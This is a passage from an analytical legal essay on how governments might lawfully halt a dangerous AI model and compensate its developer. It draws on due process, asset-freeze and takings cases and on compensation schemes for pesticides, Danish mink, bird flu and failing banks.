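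However, Wingtech did not regain control. In October 2025, Nexperia's non-Chinese executives had separately asked an Amsterdam court to investigate how the company was run. The court removed the Chinese managers and took away most of Wingtech's voting rights while the case continued. In February 2026, the court ordered a full investigation and kept those measures in place, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026).

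Wingtech, the Chinese owner of Nexperia, is seeking more than $8 billion from the Netherlands under the investment treaty between the Netherlands and China (NL Times, *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover*). Wingtech announced in May 2026 that it would begin arbitration. No public report shows that a tribunal has started work, and Wingtech has received no money.

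*A Crash Foretold*, a Wolters Kluwer analysis published soon after the suspension, doubts that the order was an expropriation. A state can expropriate a company by taking over its management even if production continues, but the minister had not yet blocked any particular decision. It considers a claim of unfair treatment more plausible, because the Netherlands had stretched a law meant for war and similar emergencies. But a mistake about national law isn't enough for such a claim, and an earlier tribunal required something like "a blatant disregard of the applicable law".

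The treaty has no security exception, so the Netherlands would have to rely on the general defence of necessity in international law. That defence requires a grave and imminent danger that the state could not avert in any other way. The government described its order as a precaution against a future emergency, which makes the defence hard to establish. A government that halts an AI model because of what its successor might do would face the same problem.

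Wingtech also has to prove that the minister's order caused its losses. The order lasted fifty days, while the court's measures have lasted more than a year. International law also holds a state responsible for its courts' actions, but tribunals rarely treat an ordinary judgment as expropriation unless the court denied the investor a fair hearing or acted arbitrarily. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that the lawyer Onno Hennis considers full compensation unlikely because the standard for expropriation is high and causation is hard to show.

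The dispute has also spread to courts in China and the Netherlands. In China, Wingtech is suing Nexperia entities and managers for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and a court has frozen property worth about 2.1 billion yuan. Nexperia's Dutch company is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others in Amsterdam. The court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected the plan in November 2026 and called the managers' conduct an expropriation, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026).

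## Hearings, court review and frozen funds

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause normally requires officials to tell an owner why they are interfering with its property and to hear the owner's side. Most disputes are about when officials must do this.

### When officials may act before a hearing

In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could destroy bad food without first holding a hearing. On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors had told the North American Cold Storage Company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. When the company refused, they stopped all business at its warehouse, which normally held about $2 million of goods. The company argued that there was plenty of time for a hearing because the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court replied that somebody would have had to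 guard the barrels in the meantime, and that even a guard might not have kept them off the market.

But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, which could sue afterwards. The officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The Court also called the closure of the whole warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer had chosen not to rely on that point. An agency that suspects one model should therefore be careful about shutting down a developer's other models.

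That later lawsuit is much harder to bring today. Since 1988, most people harmed by a federal official's mistake at work have had to sue the United States rather than the official, and the government keeps its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement. A developer could rarely recover damages this way for a mistaken halt, so it has a stronger claim to some other kind of prompt hearing.

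Officials don't always need to show a danger to health before they seize a product. In Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry (1950), federal officials had made eleven seizures of a food supplement. They claimed that a booklet sold with it was misleading, but not that the supplement was harmful. The Supreme Court allowed the seizures because each one led to a court case in which the company could defend itself. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, took seriously the company's complaint that officials had brought many cases at once to destroy its business before anyone heard its defence.

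Judges now usually apply Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) to decide how much process an owner should get. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing. Judges weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing that safeguard.

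Suppose one halt in five is mistaken and a hearing reliably exposes the mistake. Holding the example firm's hearing on day 7 instead of day 60 would then avoid 53 days of losses, or $795 million, for each mistaken halt. The average saving across all halts would be $159 million each, far more than a hearing costs. A hearing before the halt is harder to justify, because the model may hurt people while the lawyers prepare.

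It also matters whether the owner could hide the property. In United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property (1993), the government had seized a house in Hawaii more than four years after police found marijuana there. The Supreme Court held that the owner should have had notice and a hearing first, since nobody can move a house and officials could have blocked a sale in other ways. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre building, but less to chips, which are easier to remove, or to model weights, which an employee can copy without anyone noticing.

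In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that owners of seized movable property have a right to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to a separate, earlier hearing on whether police can hold the property until the forfeiture case ends. Two women had sought such an early hearing after lending their cars to people whom Alabama police then arrested for drug offences. The state had seized the cars and, within 10 and 13 days, begun forfeiture cases to keep them permanently. A delay can become so long that it violates due process, but the Court had tolerated 18 months in a 1983 case. According to the Federalist Society's summary of her dissent, Justice Sotomayor would have left lower courts to decide which forfeiture schemes need an early hearing.

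Culley weakens the position of a developer whose chips the state wants to forfeit. It matters less when an agency halts a model without planning to forfeit it, because the developer then has no upcoming trial at which to defend itself. A developer also can't secretly keep selling a model to the public, so officials who skip the hearing need evidence that the danger is too urgent to wait for one.

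### When the developer's interest begins

Due process protects only an interest the developer already has. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts are unlikely to find such an interest before a model exists, though a developer might base a claim on what it had spent before training began. They rely on Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), in which a university did not renew a professor's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he had only hoped for another contract and was not entitled to it.

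Different rules apply to a licence already in force. In Bell v. Burson (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to state when a developer's entitlement begins, and to make AI licences lapse unless the developer renews them. They also think courts would let a regulator withdraw a licence before a hearing if the model posed an imminent danger.

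Their advice would help the government if Congress introduced licensing. Without licensing, a developer can own a trained model's weights as a trade secret, so it has a protected interest as soon as there is something to keep secret. A company that has only rented chips for a future training run can claim an interest in its contracts and code, but would struggle to claim one in the model it hopes to produce.

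### What officials must disclose

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace that the US Navy used. CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, restricted work at the sites, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before the president decided, though officials could withhold the classified evidence. The court also held that Ralls owned the projects under state law, despite the government's objection that it had bought them without asking for clearance.

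European judges have demanded more. In October 2001 the United Nations listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his funds. In its first Kadi judgment (2008), the EU Court of Justice accepted that the freeze had to come as a surprise, because a warning would have let him move the money. But officials had to give him their reasons at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards, and they never did. The court found that this violated his rights to property and to defend himself. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure.

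The EU then sent Kadi a summary of reasons and kept his funds frozen. In the second judgment (2013), the Court of Justice held that a freeze needs at least one reason with a solid factual basis. Officials may have good reasons to withhold evidence from the person concerned, but the judges must be able to see it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If officials refuse to show it to the judges, the judges decide the case without it. Nobody had produced evidence for the allegations against Kadi, so he won, by which time the freeze had lasted more than ten years.

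Officials can often share the evidence against an AI model more safely than evidence against a suspected terrorist. If a spy learned of a prompt that makes a model write attack code, officials could protect the spy's identity and still give the developer the prompt, which its engineers need to fix the model. When an order gives no reasons, as with the letter of June 2026, the developer has nothing specific to answer.

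### How an American freeze works

Most American security freezes come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The president first declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The office can then block property in which any foreigner has an interest, and since 2001 it has been able to do so while still investigating. Anyone in the United States who deals with a blocked company without a licence risks prosecution, so customers can't pay it and suppliers can't serve it.

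*KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, is the fullest judicial examination of such a freeze. In February 2006 the Treasury blocked about $1 million belonging to KindHearts, an Ohio charity, and said it was investigating whether the charity supported Hamas. KindHearts objected in April. More than a year later the Treasury sent it 35 documents, 20 of which did not mention KindHearts, and then misplaced the 1,369 pages of evidence the charity sent in reply. In 2007 the Treasury told KindHearts that it would review the secret evidence for release. Fourteen months later it had reported no progress, but after KindHearts sued, the Treasury said it could finish the review within thirty days.

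Judge James Carr held that the Treasury had violated the charity's rights in two main ways. First, the freeze was a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, which covers any meaningful interference with possession, even if the owner keeps title. The Treasury therefore needed probable cause and a judge's approval before it acted. Carr said an emergency might justify an exception, but the Treasury had investigated before it acted and could not show that it had lacked time to ask a judge. Second, the Treasury had violated due process by failing to promptly disclose its unclassified evidence and give KindHearts a meaningful hearing.

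The ACLU's *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner, et al*, a page from the charity's own lawyers, calls this the first ruling to require a warrant for such a freeze. The Ninth Circuit later required one in another charity's case, but other courts have disagreed. Carr did not immediately lift the freeze on KindHearts, because he still had to consider whether better procedure would have made a difference. The charity eventually settled and never reopened. The Charity & Security Network reports that the agreement allowed it to distribute its assets.

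Those first documents came 460 days after the freeze. If the example firm waited that long to learn why its newest model had been shut off, it would lose $6.9 billion.

### Why courts rarely call a freeze a taking

KindHearts concerned unlawful procedure. Owners who instead demand compensation for a freeze have nearly always lost, often because the government never took title to the assets. The trial judge in Chichakli v. Szubin gave that reason, according to the Fifth Circuit on appeal. A freeze's length alone has not changed the result. For example, one court found no taking after a Cuban company's assets had been frozen for 18 years.

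In the Federal Circuit case *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), Chris Paradissiotis, a Cypriot oil executive, lost the entire value of his options to buy 2,250 shares in an American company. The Treasury froze the options because he was a director of a company that Libya controlled, and refused to let him use them before they expired in 1997. He suggested that the Treasury could have let him exercise the options and frozen the proceeds. The judges answered that even this would have let a Libyan agent profit, and that sanctions "would hardly be sanctions" if their targets could claim compensation. They also thought he had taken a known risk, since the Libyan sanctions were already in force when he became a director.

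Neither reason fits an American AI developer well. A safety freeze is meant to prevent harm, and it still does so if the government later pays for the losses. The developer also did not join a company that was already under sanctions. The government's better argument is the court's broader principle that valid national security measures may destroy the value of contracts without the government owing compensation.

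James Tindall, an American shareholder in the Russian bank Sberbank, lost on that principle although nobody accused him of anything. He had about three months after the sanctions of February 2022 to sell his shares to a foreigner, but he protested instead and offered to sell or rent them to the government. The Court of Federal Claims rejected his takings claim in 2023. He sued again because the government was still holding the shares, but the Federal Circuit held in *Tindall v. United States* (2026) that he could not bring a second case on the same facts. A developer should therefore put its best evidence into its first claim, even if the freeze continues for years. Tindall had no lawyer, so the courts have not yet heard the strongest version of his argument.

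The Congressional Research Service (2004) concluded that the Takings Clause places few limits on how the government responds to international threats. The exceptions it found mostly involved private property that the military had put to its own use away from the battlefield.

### When a freeze shuts down the developer

If the Treasury blocked all of the example firm's property, the firm could not pay its engineers, electricity bills or cloud suppliers. The older models would soon go offline too, and the net loss would rise from $15 million a day to at least $45 million, or $1.35 billion over thirty days. Engineers who missed a month's pay might join a competitor, and a court order lifting the freeze would not bring them back.

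The firm would still have title to everything, but it could not run its chips, sell them or borrow against them. A court that looked only at title would find no taking. An Oregon federal court, whose decision Carr discussed in KindHearts, used a more practical test. Under that test, a freeze is a taking if the government appropriates the property for its own use or eliminates "all economically valuable use". The firm's case would then grow stronger with each month the freeze lasted and each licence the government refused. The D.C. Circuit suggested in 1970 that a freeze might raise a takings question if it continued indefinitely.

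Officials can prevent most of this damage by licensing payments for wages, electricity, computing for the permitted models, and lawyers. The EU rules in Kadi's case allowed payments for basic expenses, and the judges counted this in favour of the freeze's proportionality. By contrast, KindHearts' lawyers asked for $46,000 from its frozen funds and received $27,040 after nearly three years. Carr found no constitutional right to use frozen money for legal fees, but he held that the Treasury had decided this request arbitrarily. If officials are worried only about what a model can do, a halt addresses that directly, so they have little reason to freeze the payroll.

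### A timetable for an AI halt

The cases support a timetable like this one for an urgent halt, though they do not set exact deadlines. The last column shows the example firm's net loss by each deadline.

| Deadline | Step | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| With the order | Written reasons | None |
| Day 2 | Unclassified evidence, and a summary of the rest | $30 million |
| Day 5 | First hearing | $75 million |
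| Day 14 | Independent technical report | $210 million |
| Day 21 | Expiry unless renewed | $315 million |

**Written reasons.** The notice should identify the legal power used, the dangerous capability, and the repair or test result that would end the halt. The Treasury gave KindHearts little more than a list of legal grounds, and Judge Carr held that this was not enough. The first Kadi judgment supports giving reasons immediately, because surprise is no longer needed once the model is off.

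The two-day limit for evidence follows from Ralls and KindHearts, which both require officials to disclose unclassified material. Officials should already have this material because they have just relied on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, also sets a 48-hour limit, but for an appeal.

**First hearing.** A five-day deadline for the first hearing is probably stricter than American courts would require. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official. But a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. There is no such assurance when an agency halts a developer, who can lose far more in 90 days. The agency should have to prove the danger, as Chicago's inspectors would have had to in court. Someone outside the agency should preside, though Carr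 accepted that the head of the Treasury office could hear a challenge to his own freeze.

No American case requires an independent technical report. The best support for one is the second Kadi judgment, which requires courts to check that allegations have a solid factual basis. Judges can't easily do that for an allegation about a model without expert help. The reviewers should repeat the agency's test, try the developer's repair, and run the same test on competing models. The nine days after the hearing may be too short for a full evaluation but should be enough to check one disputed capability.

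A halt should expire unless the agency renews it, and the agency should be able to renew it only after showing the developer its current evidence and hearing the reply. EU law already requires this when officials extend a freeze, because they no longer need to take the target by surprise. Sporrong, the Swedish case about building bans that lasted for years, also supports a time limit. An official could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model return to use, so a judge should be able to extend the halt by a few days while the agency finishes its case.

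Good suggests that when the danger is months away, as with a model the firm has not begun to train, the agency should go through the first four steps before it orders anything.

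## What past safety measures paid and how to calculate the sum

A prompt hearing can shorten a halt, but it doesn't repay the developer for what it has already lost. Courts have rarely ordered governments to compensate for such losses. Legislatures have sometimes passed laws to do so anyway, and they had to decide practical questions that judges seldom reach, such as which losses count and whose budget the money comes from.

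### Banned pesticides

In 1972 Congress promised to compensate people who still held a pesticide after the Environmental Protection Agency had suspended and cancelled it. EPA (1988) lists farmers, dealers and manufacturers among those who could claim up to the cost of the pesticide. The promise mattered most to people who had stocked up for the growing season just before an urgent ban.

By the late 1980s, compensating owners of banned pesticides had become expensive for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Claims over the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex and the fumigant EDB came to more than $30 million, while the annual operating budget of the agency's whole pesticide programme was about $60 million, according to *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray, 1989). Officials expected the ban on dinoseb to add as much as $40 million in claims. The agency also had to dispose of the banned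 stocks, at an estimated cost of more than $195 million.

Representative Mike Synar complained in 1987 that the cost of disposing of the pesticide EDB was "irrevocably compromising" the Environmental Protection Agency's efforts to suspend other unsafe pesticides. Others in Congress worried that having to pay compensation would make officials reluctant to ban anything. These were politicians' judgements rather than a count of abandoned bans, and the money for most of the claims eventually came from outside the agency's operating budget. Still, a regulator that might have to spend half its budget on compensation has a reason to hesitate before banning a product.

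The agency owed compensation only if it both suspended and cancelled a pesticide. Officials suspend a product when it is too dangerous to leave on sale during the slower cancellation process, so they had to pay when they acted urgently but not when they cancelled a product without suspending it. An AI law that required compensation only for emergency halts would give officials the same reason to choose the slower route.

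Congress cut the scheme back in 1988. Farmers and other end users kept an automatic right to payment, which now comes from a general Treasury fund. Manufacturers receive nothing unless Congress votes money specifically for them. Sellers must also refund customers for a banned product, unless they gave written notice at the time of sale that they would not.

The EPA used this reduced scheme after it suspended the weedkiller DCPA in August 2024 because of the risk to unborn babies. It offers farmers the cost of their remaining stock, up to its market value just before the order, and deducts any refund they get from the manufacturer. It pays nothing for crops they lose without the weedkiller. If Congress copied these rules for AI, the example firm would receive nothing for a halt. Its customers might recover what they had prepaid for a service they could no longer use, but not the cost of rebuilding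 their products around another model.

### Denmark's mink

Coronavirus spread through Danish mink farms in 2020. On 3 November the country's disease control institute warned that new strains in mink might make future vaccines less effective, and the government decided to have every mink in Denmark killed. Existing rules provided for culls only on infected farms and those within 7.8 kilometres of them. According to the Danish food ministry (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2020), a paper for a government committee had noted a month earlier that a nationwide cull would need new legislation, and estimated the cost at 6 to 11 billion kroner.

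The government needed farmers outside those zones to kill their own healthy animals. It offered a bonus of 20 kroner, later raised to 30, for each mink killed by a deadline in mid-November, according to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. Police officers telephoned farmers with a script for telling those who refused that they would lose the bonus and that the authorities would probably come and empty the farm anyway, according to DKNyt's *Rigspolitiet kendte til manglende lovhjemmel før minkopkald*. The authorities had no power to empty healthy farms outside the zones.

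The bonus in Denmark's mink cull had no legal basis until parliament passed a law on 29 December, as Københavns Universitet's *MRF 2022.78* (2022) points out. A commission of inquiry later found that the order to cull had broken the law, according to BBC's *Danish mink cull*.

The new law banned mink farming for two years, but the state agreed to pay nine years of lost earnings to farmers who closed permanently. Few could have started again without breeding stock. Only seven farms were left by August 2026, according to ERR's *Taani teeb lõpu mingikasvatusele* (2026).

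Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om fuldstændig erstatning og kompensation til minkvirksomheder* sets a starting price of 332.75 kroner per skin, adjusted for the quality of each farm's animals. Valuers subtract the farm's yearly costs per skin, including a wage for the owner, which they must set at 183.75 kroner or more. A farm with average skins and the lowest permitted costs therefore earns 149 kroner per skin, or 1,341 kroner over nine years. The valuers then discount future earnings at 5.14 per cent a year, because money paid now is worth more than money earned later.

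They also add the value that the barns and cages would still have had at the end of the nine years. If they used the value at the start, the state would pay twice, since the farm could not have earned the nine years' income without its barns. Farmers can instead choose the amount they would have received in an expropriation. A farmer who has already applied under the nine-year formula can still switch, but must show that the expropriation sum would probably be higher. In the first 201 cases, compensation for closing averaged 986 kroner per skin, according to Folketinget.

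By 2025 the expected bill for Denmark's mink cull had reached 29 billion kroner, or about €3.9 billion. In the breakdown from Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025), 13.3 billion goes to farmers for closing, 4 billion to related businesses and 4.3 billion towards demolishing the farms. Another 3.1 billion goes to administration, about half of it for the valuation commissions and their secretariat. B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026) reports that the last compensation cases should end in the third quarter of 2028, nearly eight years after the cull.

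The farmers probably got much more than a court would have awarded them. Early in the negotiations, the business ministry roughly estimated that judges would award the whole industry 4 to 5 billion kroner for closing, plus 1.8 to 2.8 billion for animals killed but not skinned, according to a parliamentary answer from Jensen and Sørensen. The farmers' bargaining position may explain the difference, because the government had needed them to do something it could not lawfully order. Anthropic was in nearly the opposite position in June 2026, when it offered the government concessions while its models were offline.

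The danger to vaccines was apparently not real, so in hindsight the cull resembles a mistaken halt. Under the compensation rules, a farmer receives the same sum whether the institute's warning was right or wrong. The commissions therefore do not have to argue about virology, but a justified measure costs as much as a mistaken one.

### Bird flu, handguns and atomic patents

The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers the market value of birds it orders them to kill because of bird flu. It pays nothing for birds that have already died of the disease, or for the months when the barns stand empty. A farmer who reports an outbreak early can therefore claim for more birds. The payments came to more than $1 billion between 2022 and 2024, and some farms collected after more than one outbreak. Since the end of 2024, large farms that have had an outbreak must pass an audit of their disease precautions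 to remain eligible.

When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, owners could choose to be paid a flat rate, a listed price or an individual valuation. They surrendered about 162,000 handguns, and the government paid roughly £90 million. Payment encouraged them to comply, but keeping a banned gun had also become a serious crime. Parliament did not compensate dealers or shooting clubs for lost business.

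The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest American example of the state taking over the ideas behind a dangerous technology. It revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material in them, and required just compensation for their owners. A Patent Compensation Board considered how useful, new and important each invention was and how much of the research the federal government had funded, and could also consider what the owner had spent. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for the patent on a method of slowing neutrons, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had discovered in Rome and American reactors had used to make plutonium for bombs.

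| Scheme | What the state paid for | Main losses left out | Did payment secure cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticides, 1972–1988 | Stocks, up to their cost | Future sales | Partly, because claims showed officials where the stocks were |
| US bird flu | Birds that officials ordered killed | Birds already dead, empty barns | Yes, it rewarded early reporting |
| Danish mink | Nine years' earnings, equipment, a speed bonus | Land, which farmers kept | Yes, through the bonus |
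| British handguns | Guns, ammunition and accessories | Lost business | Partly, alongside criminal penalties |
| US atomic patents | The revoked patents | Profits from future inventions | Little, because the Act itself revoked the patents |

A government has less need to pay for cooperation when one developer runs a model on its own servers, because officials know whom to order and can easily check that the service has stopped. The need is much greater when there are copies of the weights that officials can't find. A payment for each verified deletion could then work like the handgun scheme, except that people can copy a file before deleting it. Officials would have to limit payments to licensed copies, or people would have a reason to make more.

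### Market value on the day of the taking

If a court finds a taking, it normally awards what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day the government took the property, plus interest if payment comes later. Suppose the example firm's chips are worth $8 billion when officials seize them, but newer chips have reduced their value to $5 billion by the time of the judgment. The government still owes $8 billion plus interest. The price the firm originally paid for the chips is only evidence of their value at seizure.

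Owners and governments often disagree about the date on which property should be valued. Danish farmers whose mink were killed in November 2020 received 250 kroner for each destroyed skin, but skins sold for an average of 323 kroner at auctions in autumn 2021. The Local quotes a farmer who wanted the later price because he would have sold his skins in 2021. An American court would ask what a buyer would have paid in November 2020. That price would reflect what people then expected of the 2021 auctions, but not the auctions' results.

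A similar argument is under way in Lithuania, where fur farms must close by 2027. A court-appointed expert estimated the owners' losses at €64 million, while the owners claim €113 million. The head of their association says the expert used data from 2023, when the industry was at its lowest point, and that prices have almost doubled since (Diena.lt's *Per kelis mėnesius bus užmigdyta apie 0,5 mln. žvėrelių*). The government had set aside €3 million (TV3's *Mažeika*). AI prices can move faster than fur prices, so a compensation law should fix the valuation date before anyone knows which date will favour the owner.

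Chips can be valued from second-hand prices, but developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a valuer would have few comparable sales. The usual alternatives are to estimate the income the model would have earned or to add up what it cost to make. American courts prefer market evidence when it exists. In United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land (1979), a church group wanted about $5.8 million to build replacements for three summer camps that the government was taking. The Supreme Court held that the group was entitled only to the camps' market value, which the government had put at $485,400.

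### Why lost profits usually don't count

The government generally pays for the property it takes but not for the business the owner ran with it. In Mitchell v. United States (1925), the army took a family's land in Maryland for a weapons testing ground. The family grew and canned a special grade of corn there and could not find suitable land elsewhere, so the business ended. The Supreme Court allowed payment for the land but not for the business, because the government had not taken it over.

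One reason for the rule is that profits depend on things a court can't easily predict, such as the owner's skill and next year's competitors. Another is that a market price already includes expected profits. A buyer pays $8 billion for the example firm's chips because of what the chips can earn, so awarding both the price and those future earnings would compensate the firm twice. The Danish valuers avoided this double counting by including only what the barns would be worth after nine years.

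The rule still leaves real losses uncompensated. If the firm lost its chips overnight, it would have to pay idle engineers and might lose customers before it could buy replacements, and the market price of the chips would not cover those losses.

### Renting a laundry, or a model

A government that temporarily takes control of property normally owes rent. In Kimball Laundry v. United States (1949), the army took over an Omaha laundry in 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The lower courts awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus about $46,000 for damage to the plant.

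The Supreme Court agreed that rent was the right measure of compensation for the plant. It also held, by five votes to four, that the company could claim for its "trade routes", the customer lists and relationships it could not use while the army had the laundry. An owner whose land the government takes for good can usually move the business and its goodwill elsewhere. But Kimball was waiting to get its plant back and could not reasonably build another, so the army had in effect taken the use of its customer base too. The Court did not award lost profits, but it allowed past earnings as evidence of what somebody would have paid to use the trade routes.

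Suppose officials take over the example firm's newest model for 18 days and run it only for federal agencies. The model brings in $45 million a day after computing costs, so a tenant might pay up to $810 million to use it for that period. The firm loses only $270 million, because many of its customers move to its older models. The firm would ask for the market rent. The government would answer that the firm's loss should set the limit, and that the extra compensation in Kimball was for customers the owner could not serve, whereas this firm kept serving many of its own customers. Kimball does not settle whether the market rent or the firm's loss is the right measure.

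If officials only order the model shut off and do not use it themselves, the firm must first establish a right to compensation in court or under a statute. The sum should then start from the firm's net loss of $270 million. A law that compensated the firm for the model's gross revenue of $900 million would ignore the sales that moved to older models and the computing costs saved, and would leave the firm $630 million better off than if the halt had never happened.

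The firm might also prove losses that its daily figures omit, since some customers may sign long contracts with a competitor during the halt and never return. But a customer who only postpones a large job until the model is back has cost the firm little. An accountant would need records from several months after the halt to estimate either effect, so an immediate payment should probably be provisional.

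### Whether danger lowers the price

A sensible buyer pays less for a model with a serious flaw. Suppose the example firm's model would be worth $20 billion if it were safe, but the repair costs $1 billion, has an 80 per cent chance of working, and leaves the model worthless if it fails. A buyer who knew this would pay at most $15 billion (0.8 × 20 − 1), and less if they might have to compensate people the model had already harmed.

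The valuer should account for the model's danger but ignore the effect of the government's order on its price. Otherwise a state could ban a model and pay nothing because the ban had destroyed its market value. American courts apply a related rule to land affected by government projects. Since United States v. Miller (1943), owners generally can't claim value that the government's own project added to their land, and courts have also protected owners from a fall in value that the project caused. The pesticide law avoids most of the problem by capping payment at the market value "immediately before the issuance of the notice", according to Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018).

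Other schemes pay less when the property itself is dangerous. Britain pays for healthy birds that it kills to control bird flu but not for infected ones. In Booker Aquaculture, the EU Court of Justice thought infected fish worth little or nothing. Both approaches rely on tests that can distinguish sick animals from healthy ones. Tests of AI models are less reliable, and two laboratories may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

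A false alarm can also reduce what a developer is paid. If reports of a dangerous flaw frighten buyers on Monday and the government seizes the model on Tuesday, the developer would receive Tuesday's lowered market price, even if later tests showed that the flaw never existed. A fair law could require valuers to use later evidence about whether the model was dangerous, but ignore later changes in the market. The pesticide rule does not do this, because it uses the price just before the notice, whatever caused that price.

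### Four values for a banned model

Suppose the government permanently bans the example firm's newest model, which cost $5 billion to train. A valuer could defend several very different sums.

| Measure | Sum | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before the ban | $20 billion | What a buyer would have paid for a model it could lawfully run |
| The firm's net loss | About $6.7 billion | How much worse off the ban leaves the firm |
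| Training cost | $5 billion | What the firm spent to make the model |
| Market value after the ban | Zero | What a buyer would pay for a model nobody may run |

The $20 billion market value equals 444 days of income. If customers keep moving to the firm's older models at the same rate, the firm loses only $15 million a day over that period, or about $6.7 billion. The market value is higher because an outside buyer would not own the older models and would gain nothing when customers returned to them. The lower figure depends on the older models staying attractive for more than a year, which is doubtful when competitors keep releasing better ones.

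Training cost looks more objective than the other figures because the firm has invoices. It resembles what Germany paid its power companies for investments wasted in the nuclear phase-out. But it leaves out failed training runs. If each run costs $5 billion and only one in four produces a model worth selling, the firm spends $20 billion on average for each success, and a $5 billion refund would cover only the successful run. Cost can also overstate the loss, because the firm can probably reuse much of its code and data for its next model, and computing may have become cheaper since it trained this one.

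Valuing a banned model at zero is correct if existing law already prohibited anyone from running such a model, because the firm then lost nothing that it had a right to. The reasoning is circular if the ban itself made the model unlawful. Zero may also be too low, because the firm might still be allowed to use the weights for research or to train a safer successor, and a buyer would pay something for that.

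The gap between $5 billion and $20 billion is therefore mostly a disagreement about who should own the gains from a successful model that turns out to be dangerous. An accountant can calculate both sums but can't decide which one the government owes. A legislature that writes only "fair compensation" into an AI law leaves that decision to a judge, and the parties may spend years arguing about it.

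### Arbitrating the value

Congress has designed one procedure for valuing secrets outside the courts. When the Environmental Protection Agency used Monsanto's data to consider a competitor's pesticide, the competitor had to offer Monsanto payment. If they couldn't agree within 90 days, either company could demand binding arbitration. A competitor that refused to take part could lose its pesticide's registration, and Monsanto lost its claim to payment if it refused. Courts could overturn the arbitrator's decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

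Monsanto had to go through arbitration first, but the Supreme Court held that it could still sue the government if an award fell short of just compensation for data the government had promised to keep secret. Musser recommends a similar system for AI disclosure laws. He expects judges would be less likely to strike down a law with such a system, or to question the sums the arbitrators chose.

The procedure would work best where one developer gains from another's secret. Suppose a regulator requires every developer to install the example firm's new filter against attack code. The firm's competitors would have to pay for the filter, and an arbitrator could set the price. When a government halts a model, no company acquires it, so compensation would have to come from the government or from a fund that developers pay into.

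Congress can't use arbitration to reduce the compensation the Constitution requires. In Monongahela Navigation v. United States (1893), Congress had authorised the government to take a company's lock and dam but barred payment for the company's right to charge tolls. The Supreme Court held that judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. Congress could require an AI developer to go to arbitration first, and could offer money where the Constitution requires none. But if the government had taken the developer's model, Congress could not stop the developer from asking a court for any compensation still owed.

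### The rule for failing banks

European officials can take over a failing bank in a weekend, wipe out its shareholders and make its creditors bear losses. They can't wait for a full valuation, because customers may withdraw their money first. A 2014 EU directive therefore lets them act immediately but guarantees that no shareholder or creditor will end up worse off than in ordinary insolvency proceedings.

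Afterwards, an independent valuer estimates what each group would have received if the bank had entered insolvency on the day officials acted, and compares that with what the group actually received. A bondholder who was owed €100, received €20 and would have received €35 in insolvency is entitled to the €15 difference. The money comes from a fund that banks pay into, so a large claim does not reduce the regulator's own budget, which was a risk with pesticide claims.

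The first big test was Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that officials sold to its rival Santander for one euro in June 2017. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that shareholders and the creditors who had lost their investments would have received nothing in insolvency either. The EU's bank resolution authority confirmed in March 2020 that it owed them no compensation. Investors objected that Deloitte had also valued the bank before the sale and so was checking a decision it had helped to prepare. The EU's General Court rejected their challenges in 2023. A new AI law could still avoid this objection by requiring a different firm to do the valuation after the halt.

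AI developers need a different comparison, because a halted developer usually isn't insolvent. A law could require compensation for any loss beyond what the developer would have suffered under the mildest measure that would have dealt with the danger. The example firm lost $270 million in its 18-day halt. If the valuer finds that a filter could have replaced the halt after six days, the firm would have lost $108 million, so it is entitled to the other $162 million. If nothing short of an 18-day halt would have worked, it receives nothing. If there was no danger, no order was needed, and it receives the full $270 million.

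A bank valuer compares two sums of money. This valuer would first have to decide whether the filter would have stopped the attackers, which requires engineers as well as accountants. The law would also have to specify whether to judge the filter by what officials knew during the halt or by what tests showed later. If the halt was a mistake, that choice could determine whether the firm receives $270 million or nothing.

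## Choosing a standard: when should the state pay?

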